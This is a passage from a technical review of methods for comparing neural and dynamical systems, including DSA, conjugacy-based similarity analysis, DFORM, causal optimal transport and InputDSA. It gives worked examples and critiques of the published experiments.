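The other half of the objection concerns conjugate systems that receive a high score. A unitary operator preserves the size of every observable, meaning its root-mean-square value over the states. Godara and colleagues show that C_h does this only if h preserves the measure, which is the weight that each set of states receives in the average. If we weight states by length and take h(x) = ax + b, then

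∫ u(ax + b)² dx = (1/|a|) ∫ u(y)² dy,

so C_h is unitary only when |a| = 1.

This uniform stretch causes no problem by itself, because C_h is a unitary operator multiplied by the constant 1/√|a|, and the constant cancels when we change coordinates with C_h and its inverse. An uneven stretch does cause a problem, because no single constant can rescale C_h to make it unitary. For instance, the map h(x) = x + 0.1 sin(πx) on the interval from 0 to 1 has a slope of 1.31 at x = 0 and 0.69 at x = 1.

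The choice of observables can also make the correct alignment non-orthogonal. Let f(x) = 0.5x and h(x) = x + 2. The conjugate system is g(y) = 0.5y + 1, which is f moved two units along the line. With the constant 1 and the state as observables, the matrices are

F = the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5)
G = the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.5).

The correct alignment P has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). It is a shear, so DSA cannot use it, and the distance between F and G is 0.83.

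DSA's whitening step considerably weakens this half of the objection. Whitening rescales the coordinates using the recorded states, so the relevant measure becomes the distribution of those states. C_h is then unitary whenever the relabelled states occur in the second recording in the same proportions as the original states occur in the first. Long recordings of the tent map and the logistic map meet this condition, although the relabelling between them is far from linear. The ring deformation also met it, because Ostrow and colleagues transformed activity they had already simulated.

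The two lists must also contain corresponding observables. For example, the relabelled state sin²(πx/2) is not a weighted sum of present and past tent-map states, so delay models of the two maps generally use observables that do not correspond. Rotating the retained coordinates cannot supply the missing observables.

### Conjugacy-based similarity analysis

Godara and colleagues propose to search over relabellings instead of rotations. Their method, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), starts with a family of candidate maps h_θ, where θ stands for one or more adjustable numbers. For each candidate, least squares finds the transfer matrix P_θ that best predicts the second system's observables at h_θ(x) from the first system's observables at x:

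Ψ(h_θ(x)) ≈ P_θ Φ(x).

CSA then measures how well this matrix satisfies the relation that a conjugacy implies, and takes the lowest value over the family:

d = min ‖P_θF − GP_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖ over all θ.

For F and G from the last example and the family h_θ(x) = x + θ, the matrix P_θ has rows (1, 0) and (θ, 1), and the score is |0.5θ − 1| / √(2 + θ²). The score is 0.71 at θ = 0 and falls to 0 at θ = 2, where h_θ is the true relabelling. The method therefore gives a candidate relabelling as well as a distance. The two lists can have different lengths because P_θ does not have to be square.

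As the number of samples grows, P_θ converges to the projection of C_h onto the chosen observables. The earlier paper *On Matching, and Even Rectifying, Dynamical Systems through Koopman Operator Eigenfunctions* (2017) also looks for a correspondence between states, but uses the systems' eigenfunctions to find it.

### Three controlled comparisons

Godara and colleagues compared CSA with DSA on systems whose true relabelling they knew. Two experiments used ten logistic maps, kx(1 − x), with k evenly spaced from 2 to 4. They computed a reference table of distances between all pairs, changed how they represented one system in each pair, and checked whether the pattern of distances stayed the same. The third used delays.

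| Change to one side | CSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling by x + θ sin(πx), θ up to 0.30 | Correlation with reference stays close to 1 | Correlation falls below 0.5 |
| Legendre polynomials instead of sines and cosines | Correlation 0.977, error 0.212 | Correlation 0.671, error 0.741 |
| Smooth relabelling of a contraction, fitted with delays | Distance at most about 0.08 | Distance rises from 0 to 0.5–0.8 |

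In the first experiment, CSA also recovered the value of θ on average. In the second, the systems were identical and only the dictionaries differed. DSA's errors increased as the spaces spanned by the two dictionaries moved further apart, which supports the idea that mismatched observables cause the errors.

These two experiments show that CSA preserves a pattern of distances, which is not quite the same as detecting conjugacy. Adding a constant to every distance would change neither the correlation nor the error, so neither shows that conjugate pairs score near zero. The reference pattern is also a doubtful standard. Its distances form bands along the diagonal, which suggests that they grow with the difference in k. But four of the ten maps have k strictly between 2 and 3, and all logistic maps in that range are topologically conjugate, so a test of topological conjugacy should give 0 for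 every pair among those four.

The delay-based test comes closer to ordinary use of DSA. Godara and colleagues took contractions towards ½ at rates of 0.5 and 0.8 per step and constructed a conjugate twin of each with the relabelling

h(x) = x − (a / 2πn) sin(2πn(x − ½)).

Here a sets the strength of the distortion and n sets its number of oscillations. The experiment used 50 simulated trajectories of 150 steps for each system, and the fitted models had 100 delays and a rank of 20. Dividing the DSA distance by the square root of the rank put it on a scale comparable with CSA's. At a = 0.5 and n = 4, CSA stayed near 0.02 for ranks from 5 to 99, so its low score did not depend on one choice of rank.

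Three features of this test favour CSA. The test used the systems' known equations to compute the observables at new states, which is impossible with recordings alone. Its version of DSA projected each window onto the leading patterns but did not rescale the coordinates, as the original method's whitening does. The reported distances cover only conjugate pairs, so they do not show that CSA would assign a large distance to systems that are not conjugate.

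Whitening would probably not have brought the DSA distance to zero. The state of the 0.8 contraction approaches ½ at a single rate, 0.8 per step. The twin's state is a nonlinear function of that state, so it also contains components that decay at 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 per step. The eigenvalues fitted to the two recordings therefore differ, and no change of coordinates can align matrices with different eigenvalues.

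### How far the objection reaches

DSA's developers had apparently not replied on arXiv by early October 2026, but Ostrow and colleagues had already allowed the option of searching over all invertible matrices, which answers part of the objection. This search would correctly give a distance of 0 for the contraction that we moved two units along the line, since a shear is invertible.

But the wider search makes false matches more common. When the search covers only rotations, the line in the earlier example matches linear systems in the plane with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.81 and perpendicular eigenvectors. Searching over all invertible matrices makes it match every linear system in the plane with those eigenvalues, even though none of them is conjugate to it. The wider search also wouldn't help with the delay-based test, because the eigenvalues differ there.

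CSA has the opposite weakness. It can make conjugate systems look different if its family of candidate maps doesn't contain the true one. Godara and colleagues acknowledge that the family they used contained the true map in every experiment. A very flexible family, such as invertible neural networks, is more likely to contain the true map, but it creates another problem.

Consider f(x) = −0.5x and g(y) = 0.9y, which are not conjugate because f switches sides of the fixed point at every step and g never does. With the constant and the state as observables and the family h_θ(x) = θx, where θ is positive, P_θ is diag(1, θ) and the score is

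1.4θ / √(1 + θ²).

This score is 0.99 at θ = 1 but 0.014 at θ = 0.01, and it approaches 0 as θ does. As θ shrinks, the relabelling squeezes the first system towards the fixed point of the second until almost only the constant contributes to P_θ, and the constant matches for any two systems. Leaving the constant out of both lists would fix this example, since the score would then be 1.4 for every θ. The dictionaries in the logistic-map experiments include the constant, but the one-parameter family in those experiments cannot squeeze the states in this way.

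CSA is also not a metric, as Godara and colleagues note, whereas the exact DSA score is. *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2024) offers a family of pseudometrics for "deviation from conjugacy" that combine differences between operators with differences between trajectories.

The counterexamples show that a DSA score of 0 does not prove that two systems are conjugate, and that a high score does not prove that they are not. It is much less clear how often such errors occur in practice, because Godara and colleagues ran all their numerical tests on one-dimensional maps rather than trained networks. Researchers could estimate the rate of false differences by applying a known, reversible distortion to each network's activity and computing DSA between the original and the distorted copy. The ring deformation was one such test, on a single type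 of network. The rate of false matches is harder to measure because it requires pairs of networks that other evidence has shown to compute differently.

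## Comparing vector fields and trajectories without a fitted operator

A fitted operator omits whatever its observables cannot predict, and aligning two operators usually doesn't show which states of one network correspond to which states of the other. DFORM and causal optimal transport don't fit an operator. DFORM searches directly for this correspondence between states, while causal optimal transport compares the statistics of noisy trajectories.

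### Pushing a vector field through a map

Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2024) introduced the first method, DFORM (diffeomorphic vector field alignment for learned models), and Chen and colleagues extended it in 2025. DFORM trains a neural network to represent a diffeomorphism φ, a smooth map with a smooth inverse, from the states of one system to the states of another.

Let the two systems be dx/dt = f(x) and dy/dt = g(y). A relabelling moves the arrows of a vector field as well as the states. If y = φ(x), the chain rule gives

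dy/dt = J(x) f(x),

where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of φ's partial derivatives at x. Attaching this arrow to the state φ(x), for every x, gives the pushforward of f. DSA's rule for changing the coordinates of a matrix, CAC⁻¹, is the special case in which f is linear and φ is a rotation or reflection.

For example, let f be

dx₁/dt = −x₁
dx₂/dt = −3x₂ + x₁²

and let φ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ − x₁²). In the new coordinates the system is linear, with dy₁/dt = −y₁ and dy₂/dt = −3y₂. At the state (1, 0), the arrow of f is (−1, 1). The Jacobian there has rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1), so it turns the arrow into (−1, 3). The map moves the state to (1, −1), where the linear system's arrow is also (−1, 3).

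DFORM aims for smooth orbital equivalence, which allows the speeds to differ:

J(x) f(x) = c(x) g(φ(x)), with c(x) > 0.

It therefore compares only directions. If p is the pushed arrow at a state y in n dimensions, the orbital similarity loss is

(1/n) ‖ p/‖p‖ − g(y)/‖g(y)‖ ‖² = (2/n)(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between p and g(y). In the example, the correct φ gives a loss of 0 everywhere. Leaving the coordinates unchanged gives an angle of 45 degrees at (1, 0) and a loss of 0.29.

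Ignoring speed lets DFORM match two oscillators with different periods, but it is a drawback for memory networks. The states on a line attractor, which hold the memory, have arrows of zero length. These arrows have no direction, so the loss cannot use those states. Away from the line, a perfect integrator and a very slow leaky one have almost parallel arrows at most states, so they would score as nearly identical. Chen and colleagues also provide a version without the normalisation, which compares speeds too, and they expect it to suit continuous attractors.

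### The search and the score

In the 2025 version, φ consists of a linear map with a shift, followed by a flow. The flow carries each state for one unit of time along a vector field that a small neural network learns. Running the flow backward inverts it. A flow cannot turn a space into its mirror image, so the linear part must handle any reflection. Training adjusts the linear part first and then both parts together. Training took about 20 minutes on a V100 GPU for two 100-dimensional systems, the largest that Chen and colleagues tried.

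The similarity score also depends on the states at which the arrows are compared. If f has one attractor and g has two, a map could squeeze all the sampled states of f into the neighbourhood of one attractor of g, where the arrows match well, and the comparison would miss the other attractor. Conjugacy-based similarity analysis has a similar weakness, as the shrinking map in the previous section showed. DFORM guards against this problem by averaging cos θ separately over states sampled from each system's own space. It takes the smaller average as the orbital similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match.

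### Tests on systems with a known answer

The 2024 experiments included both equivalent and non-equivalent pairs:

| Pair of systems | Topologically equivalent? | Mean orbital similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, related by a rotation or reflection | Yes | 0.981 |
| Linear, related by another invertible linear map | Yes | 0.950 |
| Linear, with only the signs of the eigenvalues' real parts matching | Yes | 0.920 |
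| Recurrent networks of 64 units, related by a rotation or reflection | Yes | 0.925 |
| Van der Pol oscillators, related by a linear map | Yes | 0.915 |
| Linear, 75 per cent of eigenvalue signs matching | No | 0.840 |
| Linear, 50 per cent matching | No | 0.515 |
| Linear, none matching | No | −0.094 |

All the linear systems in the table have 32 dimensions. On average, the scores separate equivalent from non-equivalent pairs and fall as the mismatch grows.

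Nonlinear maps improved on linear ones, though often only slightly. Chen and colleagues (2025) aligned two Van der Pol oscillators, one with an almost round cycle and one with a strongly distorted cycle. The best linear map reached an average cosine of 0.904, and the nonlinear map reached 0.971. No smooth map can reach exactly 1 for this pair, because the repelling fixed point at the origin has complex eigenvalues in one oscillator and real eigenvalues in the other. The two oscillators are therefore topologically equivalent but not smoothly equivalent.

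The score also gives sensible results near a bifurcation, where the yes-or-no criterion is too strict. Chen and colleagues compared a line attractor with four perturbed versions of it, two with a single fixed point and two with a pair of attractors. After alignment, similarity was almost perfect between perturbed systems of the same kind and much lower between systems of different kinds. The line attractor was fairly similar to both kinds, which fits the small size of the perturbations.

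### Why the map is not unique

Even when DFORM aligned two linear systems well, the map it found was usually far from the one that had generated the pair. Moving every state forward along its trajectory by a fixed time leaves the vector field unchanged, so combining any correct map with such a shift gives another correct map. Combining it with a symmetry of the system also gives a correct map.

This ambiguity is harmless if both maps align the full systems, but it is a problem if the comparison uses only linear approximations. The system dx/dt = x − x³ has attractors at −1 and 1, and the map y = 2x turns it into dy/dt = y − y³/4, with attractors at −2 and 2. Near the origin, the linear approximation of both systems is growth at rate 1. The map y = 5x aligns these approximations exactly, as y = 2x does, but it sends the attractor at x = 1 to y = 5, from which the second system moves quickly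 towards 2.

Chen and colleagues argue that this problem affects any alignment based on an inexact linearization, including one built from a list of basis functions. But they acknowledge that restricting the search to rotations and reflections, as DSA does, removes most of the ambiguity. For instance, this restriction rules out the incorrect map y = 5x, but it also rules out the correct map, y = 2x.

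DFORM can fail in the same way if most of its sampled states lie near the origin. In tests on recurrent networks of up to 128 units, some runs matched the Jacobians at the origin almost perfectly but misplaced the other fixed points. When a rotation or reflection related the two networks, the best of five runs recovered the fixed points almost exactly. For other linear maps, the best run's fixed-point similarity was generally above 0.9. These results are somewhat optimistic because Chen and colleagues chose the best run by how well it aligned the fixed points and used the true map to sample states from the second network. With two separately trained networks, a user wouldn't know the true map and would have to choose the run by its loss.

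### What a failed search shows

When DFORM returns a low similarity, either no good map exists or the search failed to find it. In the 2024 results, the search failed often enough to matter. Chen and colleagues kept the best of three runs for each of 30 equivalent pairs of Van der Pol oscillators, and 22 pairs exceeded 0.99. The mean over all 30 was 0.915, so the other eight must have averaged about 0.7. That is lower than the 0.84 for linear systems that really differ in a quarter of their signs. In another test, on equivalent systems with two attractors and a saddle, 26 of 30 pairs exceeded 0.99, and the other four must have averaged about 0.4.

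A computed similarity is thus a lower bound on the best similarity that any map could achieve. More runs or a more flexible network can raise it, but failed runs cannot prove that two systems are not equivalent, however many there are. Proving this requires a property that every equivalence preserves and that differs between the systems. For example, a network with three fixed points cannot be equivalent to a network with one.

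A high score doesn't prove equivalence either, because it is an average over sampled states. One network could have an extra attractor in a small region that the samples rarely reach, and this would barely change the average.

### Networks trained on a task

Chen and colleagues applied the 2024 version of DFORM to 20 networks that had to remember a location on a circle and then respond at a rotated location. A context signal set the size of the rotation. Ten networks received the context as an extra input, while in the other ten it changed the weights between units. SVCCA, which compares the trajectories' shapes, clearly separated the two designs. The vector fields were similar across designs when compared with DFORM, except in a few networks.

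Inspecting the networks supports this result, since most had a ring of slowly changing states connecting stable fixed points. The number of fixed points varied, so many of the networks were not strictly equivalent, but Chen and colleagues suggest that they would still behave alike under noise.

Like the flip-flop experiment with DSA, this one lacked control networks known to use a different mechanism. Such controls matter here because every network's rule contains the term −x, which pulls activity towards the origin and dominates when activity is large. Networks with unrelated mechanisms could therefore have roughly parallel arrows over much of the sampled region.

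### Locating saddles and invariant surfaces

A diffeomorphism cannot connect spaces of different dimensions. To compare a large network with a small system, the 2025 version keeps φ in the larger space and matches only its first few output coordinates to the small system, or template. Chen and colleagues describe two ways to do this:

- The chosen coordinates follow the template's rule whatever the values of the remaining ones. If the speeds also match, this is a smooth semiconjugacy, the relation that handled idle units earlier.
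- The states whose remaining coordinates are all zero form a surface that no trajectory leaves, and the motion on this surface follows the template. Such a surface is an invariant manifold, and it can be curved in the network's original coordinates.

The inverse of φ then maps the template's fixed points or cycles to their positions in the network. The method can find saddles because it does not simulate trajectories. Simulation almost always misses saddles, since nearly every trajectory eventually leaves them.

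In one test, Chen and colleagues joined a two-dimensional system with two attracting fixed points and two saddles to a recurrent network of 16 units, then mixed all 18 coordinates with a random rotation. DFORM matched the two-dimensional template with a similarity above 0.9 and placed the fixed points close to their true positions. In another test, the hidden feature was a saddle-type cycle. DFORM recovered it almost perfectly, although simulated trajectories showed no obvious structure.

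Both tests made the search much easier by using a template with exactly the right dynamics and drawing the training states from a band around the hidden cycle or ring of fixed points. The results show that DFORM can extract a known type of feature from nearby states, but not that it would find an unexpected saddle in a trained network.

DFORM's search must also evaluate each vector field at whatever states the current map produces, so it requires the network's equations or a model fitted to data. The equations of an artificial network are available, but a brain requires a fitted model, and any error in that model carries over to the comparison. Differences between successive recorded states can substitute for the vector field, and Chen and colleagues cite encouraging results from smooth prototype equivalence, a related method that works this way. However, these differences are available only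 at states the recorded activity visited.

### Comparing the spread of noisy trajectories

Other methods work directly with repeated noisy trials. The stochastic shape distance of Lyndon Duong and colleagues (2023) extends Procrustes distance to include some of the noise. It compares the mean activity m(t) and the covariance P(t) across trials at each time step:

d² = min over Q of Σₜ [ (2 − α) ‖m_x(t) − Q m_y(t)‖² + α B²(P_x(t), Q P_y(t) Qᵀ) ].

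Here Q is a rotation or reflection of the neurons, α sets the balance between means and covariances, and B is the Bures distance between covariance matrices. For a single neuron, B is the difference between two standard deviations. Only the Procrustes term remains when α = 0.

Lipshutz et al. (2024), in *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry*, used this distance to separate recurrent from external contributions to noisy dynamics. The covariance helps because, for a linear system with dynamics matrix A and noise matrix S, it follows

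P(t) = A P(t−1) Aᵀ + S Sᵀ.

The average input does not appear in this equation, so adjusting it cannot hide a difference in A, but adjusting the noise can. Suppose one unit retains 0.9 of its activity at each step and another retains 0.5. If we add noise with variance 0.19 to the first and 0.75 to the second, both have a steady variance of 1. Both also have a mean of zero, so the stochastic shape distance between them is 0.

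The units still differ in how strongly their activity correlates from one step to the next. In *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances*, Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024) proposed a distance that includes these correlations.

### Pairing trajectories without looking ahead

Optimal transport compares two random processes by pairing each trajectory of one with a trajectory of the other to minimize the average squared distance between them. An ordinary pairing, which gives the Wasserstein distance, can depend on the whole of both trajectories, whereas a causal pairing can depend at each step only on what has happened so far.

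Nejatbakhsh and colleagues illustrate the difference with two neurons that start at zero and end at a random value with standard deviation σ. The first neuron takes a small random step of size ε, which completely determines its final value. The second remains at zero and then jumps at random. The neurons' trajectories look almost the same if ε is small. An ordinary pairing can match their final values, because it can choose the first neuron's early step to suit the second neuron's later jump, and the distance is only ε. A causal pairing cannot do this. The first neuron's final value is already fixed before the second neuron's jump occurs, so the two are independent, and the distance is

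√(ε² + 2σ²).

With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.5, the ordinary distance is 0.5 and the causal distance is about 2.2. The paper instead gives the causal distance as √(ε² + σ²), because one of its matrix factors does not reproduce the covariance, but this error does not affect the conclusion.

For Gaussian processes, the distance has a convenient formula. Let C be the covariance matrix of a whole trajectory, with a block for every pair of time steps, and write it as C = LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above the diagonal. Each column of L then describes how a random shock at one moment affects activity at that moment and later. Over two time steps, the matrices for the units that retain 0.9 and 0.5 are

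L_x = the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44)
L_y = the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87).

The size of their difference is 0.59, and this is the causal distance between the units at α = 1. In general,

d² = min [ (2 − α) Σₜ ‖m_x(t) − Q m_y(t)‖² + α ‖L_x − Q̂ L_y R̂‖² ],

where the matrix Q̂ applies the same Q at every time step, and R̂ applies a separate rotation or reflection Rₜ to the shocks at each time t. The minimum is over Q and all the Rₜ. Rotating the shocks is legitimate because standard Gaussian noise has no preferred direction. No Rₜ can mix shocks from different times, which is how the formula prevents a pairing from looking ahead. The Wasserstein distance allows such mixing, so it is never larger than the causal distance.

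The algorithm alternates between updating Q and updating the Rₜ. Each update is an ordinary Procrustes problem with an exact solution, but the alternation might not reach the global minimum.

### Equal means and equal momentary noise

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues extended the comparison of three systems, one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single fixed point, in which adjusted inputs give all three the same average trajectory. They first simulated the system with two attractors and recorded its mean and covariance at every step. For each of the other two systems, they chose the input that reproduces the mean, then added noise to make up the difference between the recorded covariance and the covariance the system's own dynamics would produce.

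The Procrustes and stochastic shape distances could not distinguish the three resulting systems. The causal distance separated all three, and so did DSA with well-chosen settings. The results were similar for two systems used to model movement preparation. One had small preparatory activity that determined a later movement, while the other had only the movement-related activity. As the preparatory activity shrank, the Procrustes and stochastic shape distances between the systems went to zero, but the causal and DSA distances did not.

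The causal distance adds less when the systems differ in their noise at individual time points. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues used two versions of a text-to-image diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many steps. For each of ten prompts, such as "bird" or "car", they generated three sets of 60 trajectories from each version. The causal and stochastic shape distances both grouped the trajectories by prompt, but Procrustes distance and DSA did not. Because the stochastic shape distance also succeeded, the experiment supports accounting for noise but gives little evidence that correlations across time were necessary.

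### What the causal distance measures

Causal optimal transport compares what two systems do under given conditions rather than their rules alone, so the distance is positive when the same rule runs with different levels of noise. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues confirmed this with five one-unit systems that differed only in noise, which DSA correctly treated as alike. Different inputs or starting states also increase the distance. The method aligns coordinates only by rotation or reflection, so it would also separate a network from a nonlinearly distorted copy of itself. These properties are reasonable for comparing a model with a recording made under matching conditions, but they make the distance unsuitable as a test of conjugacy.

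It also uses only means and covariances, so it can miss differences between non-Gaussian processes. Like a delay model, it cannot distinguish the logistic map with k = 4 from independent random numbers with the same mean and variance if the map's starting states follow its long-run distribution.

The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, because with 100 neurons and 100 time points it has about 50 million distinct entries. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues reduced the diffusion trajectories from 16,384 dimensions to 10 before computing distances.

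### Archetypes, conjugacy tests and local geometry

Ságodi and Park's Dynamical Archetype Analysis (2025) matches a system to a library of simple ones. Like DFORM, it learns a nonlinear diffeomorphism, but Chen and colleagues explain that it minimises the mismatch between time-aligned trajectories, so it compares speeds as well as directions. This makes it better suited to memory networks, where a slow drift matters. However, small errors in speed accumulate. Two oscillators whose periods differ by 1 per cent are half a cycle apart after 50 cycles, even if their vector fields are almost identical.

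Paweł Dłotko and colleagues developed tests of topological conjugacy for time series. One test takes a group of neighbouring states in the first recording and maps them into the second in two ways, by advancing them in time and then applying a candidate relabelling h, and by applying h first and then advancing them. If h is a conjugacy, the two results should nearly match. The tests need no operator or fitted vector field, but they do need a candidate h. A poor result is evidence against that candidate, but another relabelling might still work.

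Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compare systems through pullback metrics. For a map with Jacobian J, the pullback metric is JᵀJ, which determines how much the map stretches or shrinks a small step in each direction. Conjugate systems can have different pullback metrics. For example, the rules x → 0.5x and x → 0.8x are conjugate, but their metrics are 0.25 and 0.64. The metric can also reveal transient growth that the eigenvalues don't show. The earlier matrix R, with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5), stretches some small steps by a factor of up to 1.4, although both its eigenvalues are below 1.

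Local geometry also matters when networks store memories as fixed points. Suppose networks A and B each store a direction on a ring of fixed points, but A uses more of its ring's length for directions near north. Without input or noise, the state of neither network moves along its ring, so any continuous, reversible matching of the rings is a conjugacy between the dynamics on them. With equally strong noise along both rings, A would remember directions near north more accurately than B.

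## Comparing systems driven by inputs

Most networks of interest receive inputs while they compute. DSA and the spectral distances treat every network as autonomous, so any regularity in the input becomes part of the fitted rule. The same network can therefore appear to have different dynamics when it receives different inputs.

### How an autonomous fit absorbs the input

Take a single unit that keeps half of its activity at each step and adds its input:

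x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t).

If the inputs are independent random numbers, a least-squares fit of the next value to the present one correctly gives 0.5. Now suppose the input changes slowly, following u(t+1) = 0.9u(t) + noise. The same fit gives 0.97, because a high value of x usually means that the input is high and will stay high for a while. With two delays the fit becomes

x(t+1) ≈ 1.4x(t) − 0.45x(t−1),

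which has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.9. The first belongs to the unit and the second to the input, but nothing in the fitted matrix says which is which.

If we swap the two numbers, so that the unit keeps 0.9 of its activity and the input keeps 0.5, the activity follows the same equation and has exactly the same statistics, so no method can distinguish the two units using only their activity. The confound can therefore hide a real difference as well as create a false one. Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2025) present *BRAID*, a method for modelling neural activity together with measured inputs, and warn that researchers who leave inputs out can mistake the inputs' dynamics for the brain's own.

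### Delay embedding with an input

In 1999, Jaroslav Stark extended Takens' theorem to systems whose input comes from a second, autonomous system, the source. If the network has m dimensions and the source has n, more than 2(m + n) readings generically reconstruct the two systems together, under some conditions on the source's cycles. The reconstruction is correct, but it includes the source, as in the example above with the eigenvalue 0.9.

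Stark and colleagues proved a version for arbitrary and random inputs in 2003. Here the delay map depends on the input sequence, so one list of readings can correspond to different states under different inputs. To predict the next reading, the embedding must contain the inputs as well as the past readings. For example, if the first two-unit network (self-weight 0.6, inhibition 0.3) receives an input to unit 1, the formula for the hidden unit becomes

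x₂(t) = (0.6x₁(t) + u(t) − x₁(t+1)) / 0.3.

Overlooking a pulse of 0.1 would change the inferred value of unit 2 by 0.33.

### Fitting the input's effect separately

DMD with control, which Joshua Proctor and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits the model

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).

It stacks the recorded states X on top of the recorded inputs U and solves one least-squares problem for both matrices:

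[A B] = X′ Ω⁺, where Ω is the stacked matrix.

For the single unit, this gives A = 0.5 and B = 1 with either kind of input.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, extend DSA to models of this form, but they point out that DMD with control fails when some neurons are hidden. Suppose we record only unit 1 of the two-unit network, and the input reaches only unit 2, with a weight of 1. Eliminating unit 2 from the equations gives

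x₁(t+1) = 1.2x₁(t) − 0.27x₁(t−1) − 0.3u(t−1).

The fitted input weight is −0.3, which is the inhibition unit 2 exerts on unit 1. A second network with the same input connections but an inhibition of 0.2 would have a fitted input weight of −0.2, so a difference in recurrent weights would appear in the comparison as a difference in the inputs' effect.

Huang and colleagues avoid this with subspace identification, a family of methods from control theory. It assumes that a hidden state x follows the model above and that we record y(t) = Cx(t). They apply it to lifted data, in these steps:

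1. For each time point, collect a window of past inputs and outputs and a window of future ones.
2. Remove from the future outputs, and from the past data, whatever the future inputs explain linearly.
3. Predict what remains of the future outputs from what remains of the past data. The past can affect the future only through the present state, so the predictions form a product ΓX, where the columns of X are states and Γ stacks C, CA, CA² and so on.
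4. Separate the two factors with a singular value decomposition, keeping r dimensions.
5. Regress each estimated state on the state and input one step earlier, which gives A and B.

In the example, the fourth step recovers a two-dimensional state. The inhibition can then appear in A, leaving B to describe only the input's direct effect. The third step also discards noise that is unpredictable from the past.

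The factors are unique only up to an invertible change of coordinates. The published algorithm chooses the coordinates by dividing the singular values equally between the two factors, so the factors' scale depends on the recording. If we double the inputs to a linear network, its activity doubles too, and the fitted B shrinks by a factor of √2 even though the network is the same. Scaling all inputs and outputs to a standard variance before fitting would prevent this particular error.

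### Aligning the responses to a pulse

InputDSA compares two fitted systems through their controllability matrices,

K = (B, AB, A²B, …).

The first block is the state just after a unit pulse on each input channel, the second is the state one step later, and so on. If we rotate the coordinates by an orthogonal matrix C, then A becomes CACᵀ and B becomes CB, so each block AⁱB becomes CAⁱB. The rotation now appears on one side only, and the distance

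d² = min ‖CK₁ − K₂‖² over all orthogonal matrices C

is an ordinary Procrustes problem with an exact solution. Huang and colleagues report that finding C takes about a millisecond, compared with about a second for DSA's iterative search. They then use the best C to compute two separate scores:

state score = ‖CA₁Cᵀ − A₂‖²
input score = ‖CB₁ − B₂‖².

As an example, we can compare x → 0.9x + u with x → 0.5x + u over three steps. The controllability matrices are (1, 0.9, 0.81) and (1, 0.5, 0.25), and the best C is 1. The squared distance is 0 + 0.16 + 0.31 = 0.47, the state score is 0.16 and the input score is 0. Comparing x → 0.9x + u with x → 0.9x + 2u instead gives a state score of 0 and an input score of 1. The method can therefore distinguish the two integrators that conjugacy could not tell apart earlier, where one network's left pulses moved the state twice as far.

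Huang and colleagues state that the joint distance is zero exactly when a rotation or reflection relates the two systems. This holds only if the input can reach every direction of the state space. Suppose two networks each have two unconnected units, and the input drives only the first. The first unit keeps 0.9 of its activity in both networks, while the second keeps 0.1 in one network and 0.5 in the other. The input never reaches the second unit, so the controllability matrices are identical and the distance is 0, although the state score would reveal the difference. For the same reason, the alignment favours directions that the input drives strongly. To reduce this bias, Huang and colleagues add blocks that use Aᵀ in place of A. With these blocks, the alignment stayed accurate up to at least 150 dimensions, whereas the original version began to show errors at around 30.

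### Random networks with crossed parts

The main test uses networks for which the correct answer is known. Huang and colleagues drew two recurrent matrices and two input matrices at random and combined them into four networks of 20 dimensions. They ran each network four times with different inputs and starting states, recorded only 2 of the 20 dimensions for 5,000 time points, and repeated the procedure with 100 random seeds.

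They measured how well the distances grouped the 16 recordings with a silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when the groups overlap. One example seed gave these results:

| Fitting method | Grouping by recurrent matrix | Grouping by input matrix |
|---|---|---|
| DMD, no input (DSA) | 0.60 | Not available |
| DMD with control | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace identification | 0.94 | 0.83 |

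Subspace identification was consistently the best method across the 100 seeds. Huang and colleagues then varied the size of the networks from 2 to 1,000 dimensions while still recording only two dimensions. The grouping by recurrent matrix gradually became less clear for all three methods. The grouping by input matrix stayed reliable under subspace identification but was never reliable under DMD with control.

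This is good evidence that subspace identification corrects the bias from hidden neurons. It is weaker evidence that InputDSA removes the input confound, because every run used the same kind of input, smoothed random noise. The noise differed between runs but typically varied at the same speed, so it was unlikely to distort DSA's results as in the single-unit example. A harder test would drive the same network with slow signals and then with fast ones. The two input matrices were also easy to tell apart, because Huang and colleagues drew the entries of one from a much wider distribution than those of the other.

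### Imperfect records of the input

Researchers who record from a brain rarely know its exact inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore corrupted the inputs in ten ways, such as adding noise, smoothing them or deleting parts, and recomputed the distances. The correlation between the new and original distances generally stayed above 0.75 until the error had about as much variance as the input. The state scores were the most robust and the input scores the least.

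The fitted matrices can be inaccurate even when the distances correlate well. In the earlier example of a single unit with a slow input, suppose the record of u contains independent noise with the same variance as u. Huang and colleagues' formula then gives fitted values of about 0.88 for A and 0.19 for B, when the true values are 0.5 and 1. As the noise increases further, the fitted B approaches 0 and the fitted A approaches 0.97, the value from the fit that ignored the input. Networks that receive similar inputs share this error, so the pattern of distances between them can be preserved, but if their inputs differ, a poor record of those inputs reintroduces the confound.

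A test on networks trained to make reaching movements is similarly ambiguous. When Huang and colleagues replaced the true inputs with random numbers, the state distances between stages of training still correlated strongly with those computed using the true inputs. The state score may be robust to incorrect inputs, or the inputs may have mattered little to it in that task.

### Agents that follow an odour

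Huang and colleagues also trained 15 recurrent networks by reinforcement learning to steer simulated flies to the source of an odour in a turbulent wind. At each step, each network received the wind direction and the local odour concentration. They compared the five best networks, which found the source in 20 to 65 per cent of 200 episodes, with the five worst, which never found it.

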